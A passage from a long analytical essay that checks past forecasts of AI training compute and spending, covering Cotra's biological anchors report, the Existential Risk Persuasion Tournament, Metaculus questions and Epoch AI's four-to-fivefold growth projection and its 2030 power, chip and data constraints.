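Epoch's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year is much less certain than the figures for money or chips. Some critics argue that Epoch's method overstates progress. If the true rate were 1.5-fold a year, the five-year gain would be 7.6-fold, and Cotra's forecast would have been too low by only a factor of two. Cotra probably did underestimate algorithmic progress badly, but the factor of 65 depends on Epoch's estimate.

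### Two reviews with different totals

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), adding feedback from AI systems that speed up AI research. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, replacing the assumed growth rates with Epoch's measurements, and Alexander takes his figures from that update. Crox reports that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) was expected to grow 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch measured about 12-fold. Alexander gives 3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold measured.

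The 2.5 comes from the settings in Davidson's interactive model. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing hardware grows 19%, and the fraction of that hardware used for the largest training run grows 55%. Multiplied together, these make physical compute grow 1.9-fold a year. Software research effort grows about 19% a year, including population growth, and each doubling of effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grows 1.24-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth factors gives just under 2.4, and slow hardware improvement and rounding can account for the rest.

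In his table, Alexander multiplies growth in spending, compute per dollar and the length of training runs to get "real compute", then multiplies that by algorithmic progress. His 3.6 for Cotra and Davidson together is the total including algorithmic progress. Dividing it by 1.3 for algorithmic progress implies that they expected real compute to grow 2.8-fold a year, much faster than in Davidson's settings. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch's growth in real compute alone, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

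Neither total matches Cotra's own forecast for 2020 to 2025. She expected spending to double every six months, or grow fourfold a year. With her 1.3-fold annual growth in compute per dollar, physical compute would grow 5.3-fold a year, or 6.9-fold including algorithmic progress. Her rates for after 2025 give a total of 2.3-fold a year, close to Davidson's figure.

This affects how much of the error to blame on algorithms. Alexander credits both forecasters with coming close on spending and hardware prices, and by his numbers about three-quarters of the shortfall (measured in logarithms) is algorithmic. Davidson does worse in Crox's update. Epoch's figure of four- to fivefold growth in physical compute is more than double what Davidson's settings produce, so algorithms account for only about half of his shortfall. Algorithms account for all of the shortfall in Cotra's forecast to 2025, because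 her forecast of the largest run was almost exactly right.

The update also weakens Alexander's claim that one badly estimated parameter ruined the forecast. He writes that Epoch's numbers move Davidson's date for human-level AI to 2030. In the update, the new growth rates moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The remaining years came from a separate judgment that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the estimated compute needed for full automation 5,000-fold.

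Cotra made the problem worse by using single values for these inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought the model was overconfident because it had no probability distributions for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's uncertainty about the brain spanned 20 orders of magnitude, but she allowed for almost no uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

### The reply to Alexander on LessWrong

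In a reply on LessWrong, where Cotra had posted her report, one user rejected Alexander's fairly generous verdict. Alexander had argued that the strangest of the biological estimates didn't matter because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The user compared this to an economist's growth forecast that includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens, and argued that even if the two extremes balance, nobody should trust the rest of the forecast. This is a fair objection to the model's estimates of required compute, but it doesn't apply to the spending forecast, which Cotra derived separately, from prices and company budgets.

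The reply also disputes Alexander's view that AI has advanced without a change of paradigm. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model doesn't include test-time compute, so even an accurate forecast of the largest training run would have missed its effect. One commenter partly defended her, arguing that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

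The objection most relevant to the inputs is a general one about rough estimates, that multiplying several guesses fails when one of them is far off. When each guess is within about a factor of two, some errors offset others, and five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. The method worked for Cotra's 2020 figures for spending and compute per dollar, which were off by factors of 2.0 and 2.6 in opposite directions, so the errors mostly offset each other. The model also contained an error of a factor of 65, which errors elsewhere in it were unlikely to offset.

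## Tournament and platform questions on the largest training run

Two years after Cotra's report, participants in a forecasting tournament gave much lower forecasts on similar questions. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. That was close to the amortized cost of the most expensive run known at the time, but less than a fifth of the highest estimate at cloud-rental prices. The superforecasters expected spending after 2024 to take about eight years to double, which was far too slow by either measure.

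### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The questions were mainly about the risk of human extinction and other global catastrophes, and only a few were about AI spending and compute. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

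Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate, and everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the teams competed for cash prizes. In a second post written with the institute, Hadshar explains that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

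Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, partly because forecasters have to wait so long to learn whether they were right. The wait should have mattered less for questions about 2024, but the cost of the largest training run was hard to establish even after the year had passed.

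For each quantity, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A group's forecast is the median of its members' answers at each percentile. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions on AI inputs, and only five or six of those experts specialized in AI. The experts began with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little.

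### The spending forecasts against three estimates of the outcome

The spending question was how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $10 million and $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million.

By the end of 2024, Epoch AI had estimated both the amortized cost and the cloud-rental cost of the two most expensive known training runs. The estimates for GPT-4 were about $40 million amortized and $80 million at cloud-rental prices; for Gemini Ultra, they were about $30 million and $190 million. Gemini Ultra's two figures probably differ so much because Google designs its own chips and rents them out at a large markup.

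GPT-4.5 is another candidate, though nobody outside OpenAI could have priced it at the time. It came out in February 2025, so most of its training probably took place in 2024. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would have cost about $205 million. The table gives error factors for all three outcomes, with the share of growth missed in brackets. Growth is measured from $10 million, which some of the teams took as the current cost.

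| Outcome used | Cost | Superforecasters ($35 million) | Experts ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortized | $40 million | 0.88 (10%) | 1.5 (−29%) |
| Gemini Ultra, cloud rental | $190 million | 0.18 (57%) | 0.32 (39%) |
| GPT-4.5, at Grok 4's cost per FLOP | $205 million | 0.17 (59%) | 0.29 (41%) |

The superforecasters were nearly exact on the amortized measure, and more accurate than the experts. The experts did better on the rental measure, but both groups' forecasts were far too low, and the outcome was nearly three times the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The GPT-4.5 figure is the least certain. Using Epoch's earlier estimate of the model's compute would make it about $63 million, almost exactly what the experts predicted.

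Hadshar judged in 2023 that the superforecasters' figure was "already inaccurate", because Epoch then estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million. Epoch later estimated GPT-4's amortized cost at $40 million, which made the forecast look accurate again.

The forecasts for later years were wrong by either measure of cost. From the medians for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which puts their 2050 median at about $300 million. Grok 4 passed that in 2025, at about $490 million both amortized and rented. Their 95th percentile for 2050 works out at about $1 billion, roughly what GPT-6 Astra would have cost in 2026 at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The experts' range for annual growth, 5.7–19.5%, was somewhat wider than the superforecasters' 6.4–11%, but both were well below the 34–91% that Epoch projected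 in 2023 from past trends.

### Why the forecasts were so low

Each team wrote a summary of its reasoning, and Hadshar quotes these at length. The low forecasts mostly came from multiplying the current cost by a modest factor. The high ones started from an estimate of what a company or government could afford, based on figures such as technology companies' budgets or the share of GDP spent on past megaprojects, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards it. Cotra had used the second approach.

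Even the current cost that the teams used was doubtful. One team thought training costs had been "stuck" at about $10 million for several years, and another cited $4.6 million for GPT-3. The teams treated the slow growth since 2017 as normal, but it turned out to be temporary.

One team also drew the wrong lesson from the criticism of OpenAI's 2018 trend. It noted that the trend implied a run costing $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies' total budgets, and concluded that current growth couldn't last many more years. This is a good argument against tenfold growth a year, but it hardly applies to threefold growth. A cost that starts at $10 million and triples every year reaches only $2.4 billion after five years.

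Another argument was based on DeepMind's results with Chinchilla, a language model it had described earlier in 2022, which suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team inferred that a shortage of data would lead to smaller models and less compute, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But training a model of a given size on more data takes more compute, by the formula of six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM, the largest run in this report's table for 2022.

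Some teams pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, part of the same downturn that had made Cotra less confident of a billion-dollar run. One suggested that researchers had been "showing off" and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. Others expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to make large budgets unnecessary. But cheaper computation can also make larger runs more worthwhile, and spending on the largest runs rose as chips improved.

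The teams did not visibly allow for unreleased models, although the question counted them. Cotra had guessed that the largest secret run cost two to eight times as much as the largest published one. Multiplying the superforecasters' median by those factors gives $70 million to $280 million, a range that includes both higher outcomes in the table. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the last forecasts, so it had probably finished or nearly finished training the model while the forecasters were still debating.

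### The price of computing

Tournament participants also forecast the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor. The superforecasters' median for 2024, converted to Cotra's units, was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. They expected the price to halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's model.

Much of the error in this forecast came from mistakes about prices at the time. The question's description linked to a Wikipedia article with old prices, and five of the eight forecasters in one team relied on faulty data. The team warned in its summary that many people had predicted future prices worse than those already available, and that readers should treat its forecast as faulty for every date.

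Even so, the median was fairly close to the 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that xAI got for Grok 4. Its error factor was 0.7, against 0.39 for Cotra's 2020 forecast and 3.7 for her 2022 revision. Hadshar judged the revision more accurate in 2023, but by this measure the 2020 forecast was closer. The comparison is loose because the tournament question was about a chip's retail price when it goes on sale, and converting that price to FLOP per dollar depends on how long the chip lasts and how fully its owner uses it.

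### The superforecasters against Cotra

Cotra's billion-dollar forecast was for 2025, a year later than the tournament's. At the fourfold annual growth she assumed, it implies about $250 million for 2024. That is 1.3 times Gemini Ultra's rental cost, while the superforecasters' $35 million was 5.4 times too low. The superforecasters were much closer on the amortized measure, because $250 million is more than six times GPT-4's cost.

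For 2025, the choice of measure no longer matters. At their average growth rate, the superforecasters would have predicted about $38 million, a thirteenth of Grok 4's cost. The experts would have predicted about $63 million to $72 million, too low by a factor of seven or eight. Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of two. The superforecasters did much worse even though they had more information, since she made her forecast two years before they made theirs, when known runs cost about $1 million.

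### The accuracy report and the simple rules

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarizes how participants did. It lists resolved questions on bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress, but gives no score for the spending question. That question would have been hard to settle because developers rarely publish their costs, it covered secret runs, and the two standard ways of calculating cost gave different answers. The rules provided for a panel of experts if no authoritative source existed, but the panel would still have had to choose between the two methods.

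Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Training costs are neither, so this result may not hold for them.

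On the spending question, a no-change forecast of $10 million would have been too low by a factor of four on the amortized measure and 19 on the rental measure, so the superforecasters clearly beat it.

The trend rule is harder to apply. Using data up to July 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Over two and a half years, that is a 17-fold increase. For the end of 2024, the rule gives $55 million if it starts from Epoch's $3.27 million estimate for Minerva, and about $170 million if it starts from the teams' $10 million. The lower figure is 1.4 times the outcome on the amortized measure, and the higher one is about 12% below the outcome on the rental measure. The rule therefore works well if the starting cost and the outcome use similar accounting. In April 2024, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that costs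 were still roughly tripling each year (Fortune, 2024).

The growth rate, which Epoch published after the tournament had closed, describes machine-learning systems generally. A trend fitted only to the record-setting runs since 2017 would have been much flatter. Forecasters in 2022 had to choose which trend to extend, and the superforecasters extended the flatter one.

### Metaculus questions on compute and cost

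Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, had been forecasting the largest training run since before the tournament. The table gives the main results for questions on training runs, using the site's weighted forecast for the two compute questions and the community median for the others.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by January 2022 | 16,229 petaflop/s-days (1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 13,542 (1.2 × 10²⁴) | 1.2 |
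| Largest training run by February 2023 | 57,278 petaflop/s-days (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 31,713 (2.7 × 10²⁴) | 1.8 |
| Most expensive training run, probably for 2023 | $127.7 million | $178 million | 0.72 |
| US government finds that a model used 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026 | 90% | Annulled | None |

The two compute forecasts come from Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021). Users made them about 12 and 22 months ahead, and both outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For January 2022, the community median from 43 forecasters was 16,980 petaflop/s-days, almost the same as the weighted forecast. The forecasters overestimated growth from GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days by 14% for the first date and 27% for the second. They did much better than a rule of fourfold growth a year, which would have given about 35,000 and 158,000 petaflop/s-days.

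However, the February 2023 result depends heavily on whether GPT-4 counts. OpenAI released the model a month later but had almost certainly finished training it by February, using an estimated 243,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. If Metaculus had counted it, the forecast would have been about four times too low instead of 1.8 times too high, and the fourfold rule would have been closer.

Both questions came from a prize tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had overestimated progress in compute and underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Most of the compute questions had little to do with training AI. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations. The largest errors were on graphics chips. Forecasters expected performance per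 dollar in January 2022 to be three times the actual figure, an error Prieto attributes to a temporary price spike caused by supply problems and cryptocurrency mining. The 2022 superforecasters had made the opposite error, overestimating the price of computing because their data were old.

The cost question, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), opened in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. Seventeen people made forecasts for the first year, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from $60 million to $214 million. Metaculus settled it at $178 million, close to Gemini Ultra's rental cost, which was probably the measure it used. If it had used GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million instead, the forecasters' median would have been three times too high. They expected nearly four times the cost that superforecasters had predicted for the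 end of 2024, but unlike the superforecasters, they had seen GPT-4.

Questions about thresholds don't require an exact figure, but they can still be annulled. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) required an official finding that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The community put the probability at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, probably because President Trump that day revoked the executive order requiring developers to report runs of this size. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model above the threshold in Epoch's data, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The forecasters were right that such a model would appear before 2026, but their forecasts were not scored because of the annulment.

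These are only some of the relevant questions; Metaculus' *AI Training and Compute* series alone has 23. The last part of the maximum-compute question is still open and due at the end of 2030, with a community median of about 72 million petaflop/s-days, or 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year to reach that median from the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is also open and depends on whether a run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. GPT-6 Astra is so close to that threshold that a small revision to its estimated compute could decide the answer.

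## Epoch AI's projection of four-to-fivefold growth a year

In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended growth of four- to fivefold a year as the baseline for forecasts of training compute. The largest training run it knew of at the time was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, from December 2023. Growth at the baseline rate from that run would reach 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra's 2020 forecast of total compute was about as accurate over a much longer period, but only because two errors cancelled.

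### How Epoch fits the trend

Epoch AI starts from its database of notable models. A model is notable if it appeared in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a new best result on a recognized benchmark, was historically important or went into a widely used product. By May 2024 the database had compute estimates for 333 such models released since 2010. The 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, which gave Epoch its first estimate of the trend, had compute estimates for 98 models from the years since 2010.

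Epoch plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × release date in years

yearly growth = 10^b

A slope of 0.6 means fourfold growth a year, and 0.7 means fivefold. Epoch also tried lines with a bend, lines with a sudden jump and a curve that accelerates towards infinity. None of these fit notable models as a whole reliably better than the straight line, although Epoch couldn't rule out an acceleration.

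Epoch calculates the interval around the growth rate by bootstrapping. It draws 333 models at random from its dataset of 333, allowing repeats, and refits the line. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 90% of the slopes. Sevilla and colleagues had also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 in each round, to allow for errors in the data. Both intervals describe uncertainty about the average growth rate. They are too narrow to use as a range for the next record, because a single model can be far above or below the line.

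Most notable models are much smaller than the largest ones, so a forecast of the largest runs also needs a definition of "frontier". Sevilla and colleagues picked out models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models released around the same time. They advised against fitting a line to record-setting models alone, because a few unusually expensive projects would dominate it. In 2024 Epoch adopted a different rule, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it was released. Replacing ten with any number from 5 to 20 keeps the estimated growth rate between 5.2- and 5.4-fold a year. The change of definition had a much larger effect, raising the estimate from 3.7-fold to 5.3-fold a year on the same 2024 data.

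### From fourfold to fivefold

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 (95% interval 3.8 to 5.3). Compute for the 16 models they classed separately as large-scale grew only 2.3-fold a year. They thought the slower growth might be noise, or might reflect the chip shortage, engineering difficulties, limited budgets or unpublished models.

The 2.3-fold rate would have been a poor forecast. The trend line for large-scale models was at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in February 2022. Growth of 2.3-fold a year from that point gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at GPT-4's release, too low by a factor of about 10, and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Grok 4's, too low by a factor of about 35. Growth of 4.4-fold a year from the same point would also have been too low, by factors of five and four, because the line ran through the middle of the large models and GPT-4 was far above it.

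In 2022, Epoch AI published a projection that extended the past trend in training compute instead of forecasting spending and prices separately, as Cotra had. This method avoids predicting budgets, but it provides no reason to expect the growth to continue.

Epoch's May 2024 update had several growth rates to choose from:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
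| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | From 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Ten largest at release | From about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| All notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models at release | From mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | From August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | From July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8–6.1x |
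| Meta's largest models | From July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8–10.1x |

Epoch summarized these results as "four- to fivefold" growth and gave no probability for it. It gave little weight to the 9.5-fold rate because language models had been catching up from a low base until about mid-2020. It also set aside OpenAI's flagship GPT models, whose compute had grown 10.9-fold a year, because there were only five of them. That was a good decision, since the 10.9-fold rate would have put OpenAI's next flagship above 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the summer of 2025, and GPT-5 used less than a twentieth of that.

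The estimated growth rate for the frontier since 2018 is less certain than its interval suggests. It is 4.2-fold a year if the fitted trend line changes slope in 2018 and DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded, but 3.3-fold if they are included. It is 4.8-fold if they are excluded and the line is allowed to jump. Whether to include them probably no longer matters much, because Epoch has revised its compute figure for AlphaGo Zero and the model is no longer an outlier. The revised figure probably excludes the game simulations, which according to Epoch AI used roughly 100 times as much compute as training the model itself.

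Epoch AI later estimated from 428 notable models, the newest from September 2025, that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year (4.3 to 5.2), though the headline figure on the same page is 4.4. Release date explains only 60% of the variation in log compute among these models. The fivefold rate on Epoch's November 2026 dashboard (90% interval four to six) covers only language models that were among the five largest at release.

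Epoch's figure rose from fourfold to fivefold mostly because it changed which models it counts and from what date. In 2024, training compute for the group most similar to the current one, the ten largest language models since mid-2020, was already growing fivefold a year. The interval around that estimate, which then ran from 3.1 to 7.3, has since changed.

### The test against Grok 4

A forecast can use only information available when it was made. Epoch's reconstruction of Gemini Ultra from GPT-3 therefore doesn't count as one, and the dashboard's fivefold rate can't be tested on Grok 4, because Grok 4 is in the data used to estimate that rate. Epoch published its May 2024 range more than a year before Grok 4 came out, so that range qualifies.

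Epoch also ran a stricter test, refitting the trend using only models released before GPT-3. In that period, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending these rates from GPT-3 gives a range of 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The model's estimated training compute, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within that range, and Epoch called the projection reasonably consistent with it. But the top of the range is 15 times the bottom, and by July 2025 it would have been 50 times the bottom, so in 2020 this method could have supported only a very vague forecast.

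The 2024 test works like this:

1. The starting point is Gemini Ultra, with 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP on December 6, 2023.
2. Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, which is 581 days or 1.59 years later.
3. Fourfold growth over that time multiplies compute by 4^1.59, or 9.1, and fivefold growth by 12.9.
4. The forecasts are 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimated outcome is 5.0 × 10²⁶.

The error factors are 0.91 and 1.3, and the shares of growth missed are 4% and −11%. The next table repeats the calculation from two earlier record-setting models, with error factors in brackets.

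| Starting point | Years to Grok 4 | Forecast at 4x a year | Forecast at 5x a year | Growth rate that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ (0.74) | 1.2 × 10²⁷ (2.3) | 4.2x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.3 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ (1.05) | 8.8 × 10²⁶ (1.8) | 3.9x |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 1.6 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ (0.91) | 6.5 × 10²⁶ (1.3) | 4.3x |

If the projection starts from GPT-4, the outcome falls just below the forecast range, because GPT-4 was larger for its date than Gemini Ultra. With all three starting points, fourfold growth comes closer to the outcome than fivefold.

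The dashboard's fivefold annual rate overstates how fast the largest training run grew from GPT-3 to Grok 4. At that rate, compute would have increased 3,800-fold, but the record rose only about 1,600-fold. GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, with nearly three times the compute of any earlier model in Epoch's list. The trend line for the top five started well below GPT-3, so it has risen more steeply.

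The result also depends on the date of the test. A smooth trend will nearly always look too high just before a new record, and testing it on the day of a record makes it look more accurate than it is. Gemini Ultra held the record for 14 months, since nothing released in 2024 exceeded 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch's list. On the day before Grok 3 appeared in February 2025, the forecast from Gemini Ultra would have been 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five to seven times the largest known run. Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10²⁶, matched the top of that range.

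Uncertainty in the compute estimates limits what the test can establish. Even if the figures for Grok 4 and Gemini Ultra are each within a factor of three of the truth, with independent errors, the true growth between them could have been anywhere from about 1.6-fold to 11-fold a year. The result is good for the 2024 baseline, but it can't settle whether the right rate is fourfold or fivefold. It is also only weak evidence against the alternatives. Projecting from Gemini Ultra, the 2.3-fold rate from 2022 would have been 2.7 times too low, and the 9.5-fold rate for all language models would have been 3.6 times too high.

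### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |

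Each share is the logarithm of that source's growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The three rates multiply to 3.6, while compute grew 4.2-fold a year, because Epoch lacks complete data for some models. Among models with complete data, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilization may have contributed about 7%, but Epoch left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models. When Epoch used the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the share from more chips rose to 48%.

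Extra chips mattered even more before 2018, accounting by the same calculation for about 70% of the increase from AlexNet to Google's neural architecture search. Developers have since relied much more on longer training runs, but economics limits how long a run can get.

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An earlier start allows a longer run, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve g-fold a year, the value of a run lasting L years is proportional to

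L ÷ g^L

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln(g). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold a year, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch calculates that it will reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

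The limit is only as reliable as its weakest input, the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve twofold a year, the best length for a training run is about 12 months, and runs could keep getting longer for another year. If they improve sixfold a year, the best length is less than six months.

When training runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, and fourfold growth to 2.9-fold. Epoch suggests that developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several of them.

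### Whether growth can continue to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether fourfold growth was physically possible for the rest of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. This is also where the trend leads, since six years of fourfold growth from 5 × 10²⁵ gives 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

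| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2–45 gigawatts for one run across several US data centers | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time to process each batch of data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

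Epoch expected power to run short first. It started from the 27 megawatts that Meta needed to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses about 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 24 (4 × 2 × 3) gives about 200 times Meta's power, or 6 gigawatts.

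On the supply side, Epoch expected US data-center capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the company with the most capacity had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts. The margin between 8 and 6 gigawatts is thin for an estimate that relies on so many guesses.

A run of that size would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one H100 chip). Epoch's central estimate was that 100 million could be available to a single developer. It expected the main bottlenecks to be packaging chips and making their high-speed memory.

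Data was the most uncertain constraint. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set. Since developers usually enlarge the model and its data together, 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That falls short of 2 × 10²⁹, so the conclusion depends on also using images and video. Epoch called its conversion of these into text tokens "an extremely rough guess". Epoch left out synthetic data (text written by AI models), which could remove the limit.

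Latency is a more distant limit. Training has to finish one batch of data before starting the next, because each batch updates the model, and adding chips can't shorten the time per batch indefinitely.

Epoch estimated what training run would be possible by 2030 and left open whether companies would pay for the necessary cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This makes the analysis awkward to judge as a forecast, since Epoch could be right about feasibility even if the largest run of 2030 is a tenth the size it judged possible. The analysis also supports fourfold growth better than fivefold. Fivefold growth would lead to 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is within Epoch's range for power but four times its central figure of 2 × 10²⁹. By Epoch's calculation, a single 5-gigawatt site would reach that figure only with a run of more than 300 days, and Epoch puts the economic limit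 on a run's length at about 260 days.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again argued that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most likely reasons growth might deviate from them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch data analyst Josh You was more cautious about the pace. He thought fivefold annual growth in a company's computing capacity might be feasible but ambitious.

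Epoch's August 2024 projection implies that the largest training run would use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Grok 4 used 2.5 times as much compute as the 2025 figure, mostly because Epoch treated Gemini Ultra's compute as the level for mid-2024, when the model was already eight months old. The nearly 10²⁷ FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra is slightly above the 2026 figure. From there, compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

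Epoch AI has also used past trends to forecast that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its list up to September 2025 had three such models, although the list has no compute figure for many recent models.

Sales data already allow a partial check of the chip forecast. Epoch assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so new computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. According to Epoch's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range.

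That is close to the 2.4-fold annual growth in compute that more and faster chips have together contributed to the largest runs. If runs stop getting longer around 2027, developers can keep the largest ones growing fourfold a year only by giving them a rising share of the world's chips or using the chips more efficiently. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of what Epoch judged feasible.

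## Whether the largest runs stayed on trend after 2024

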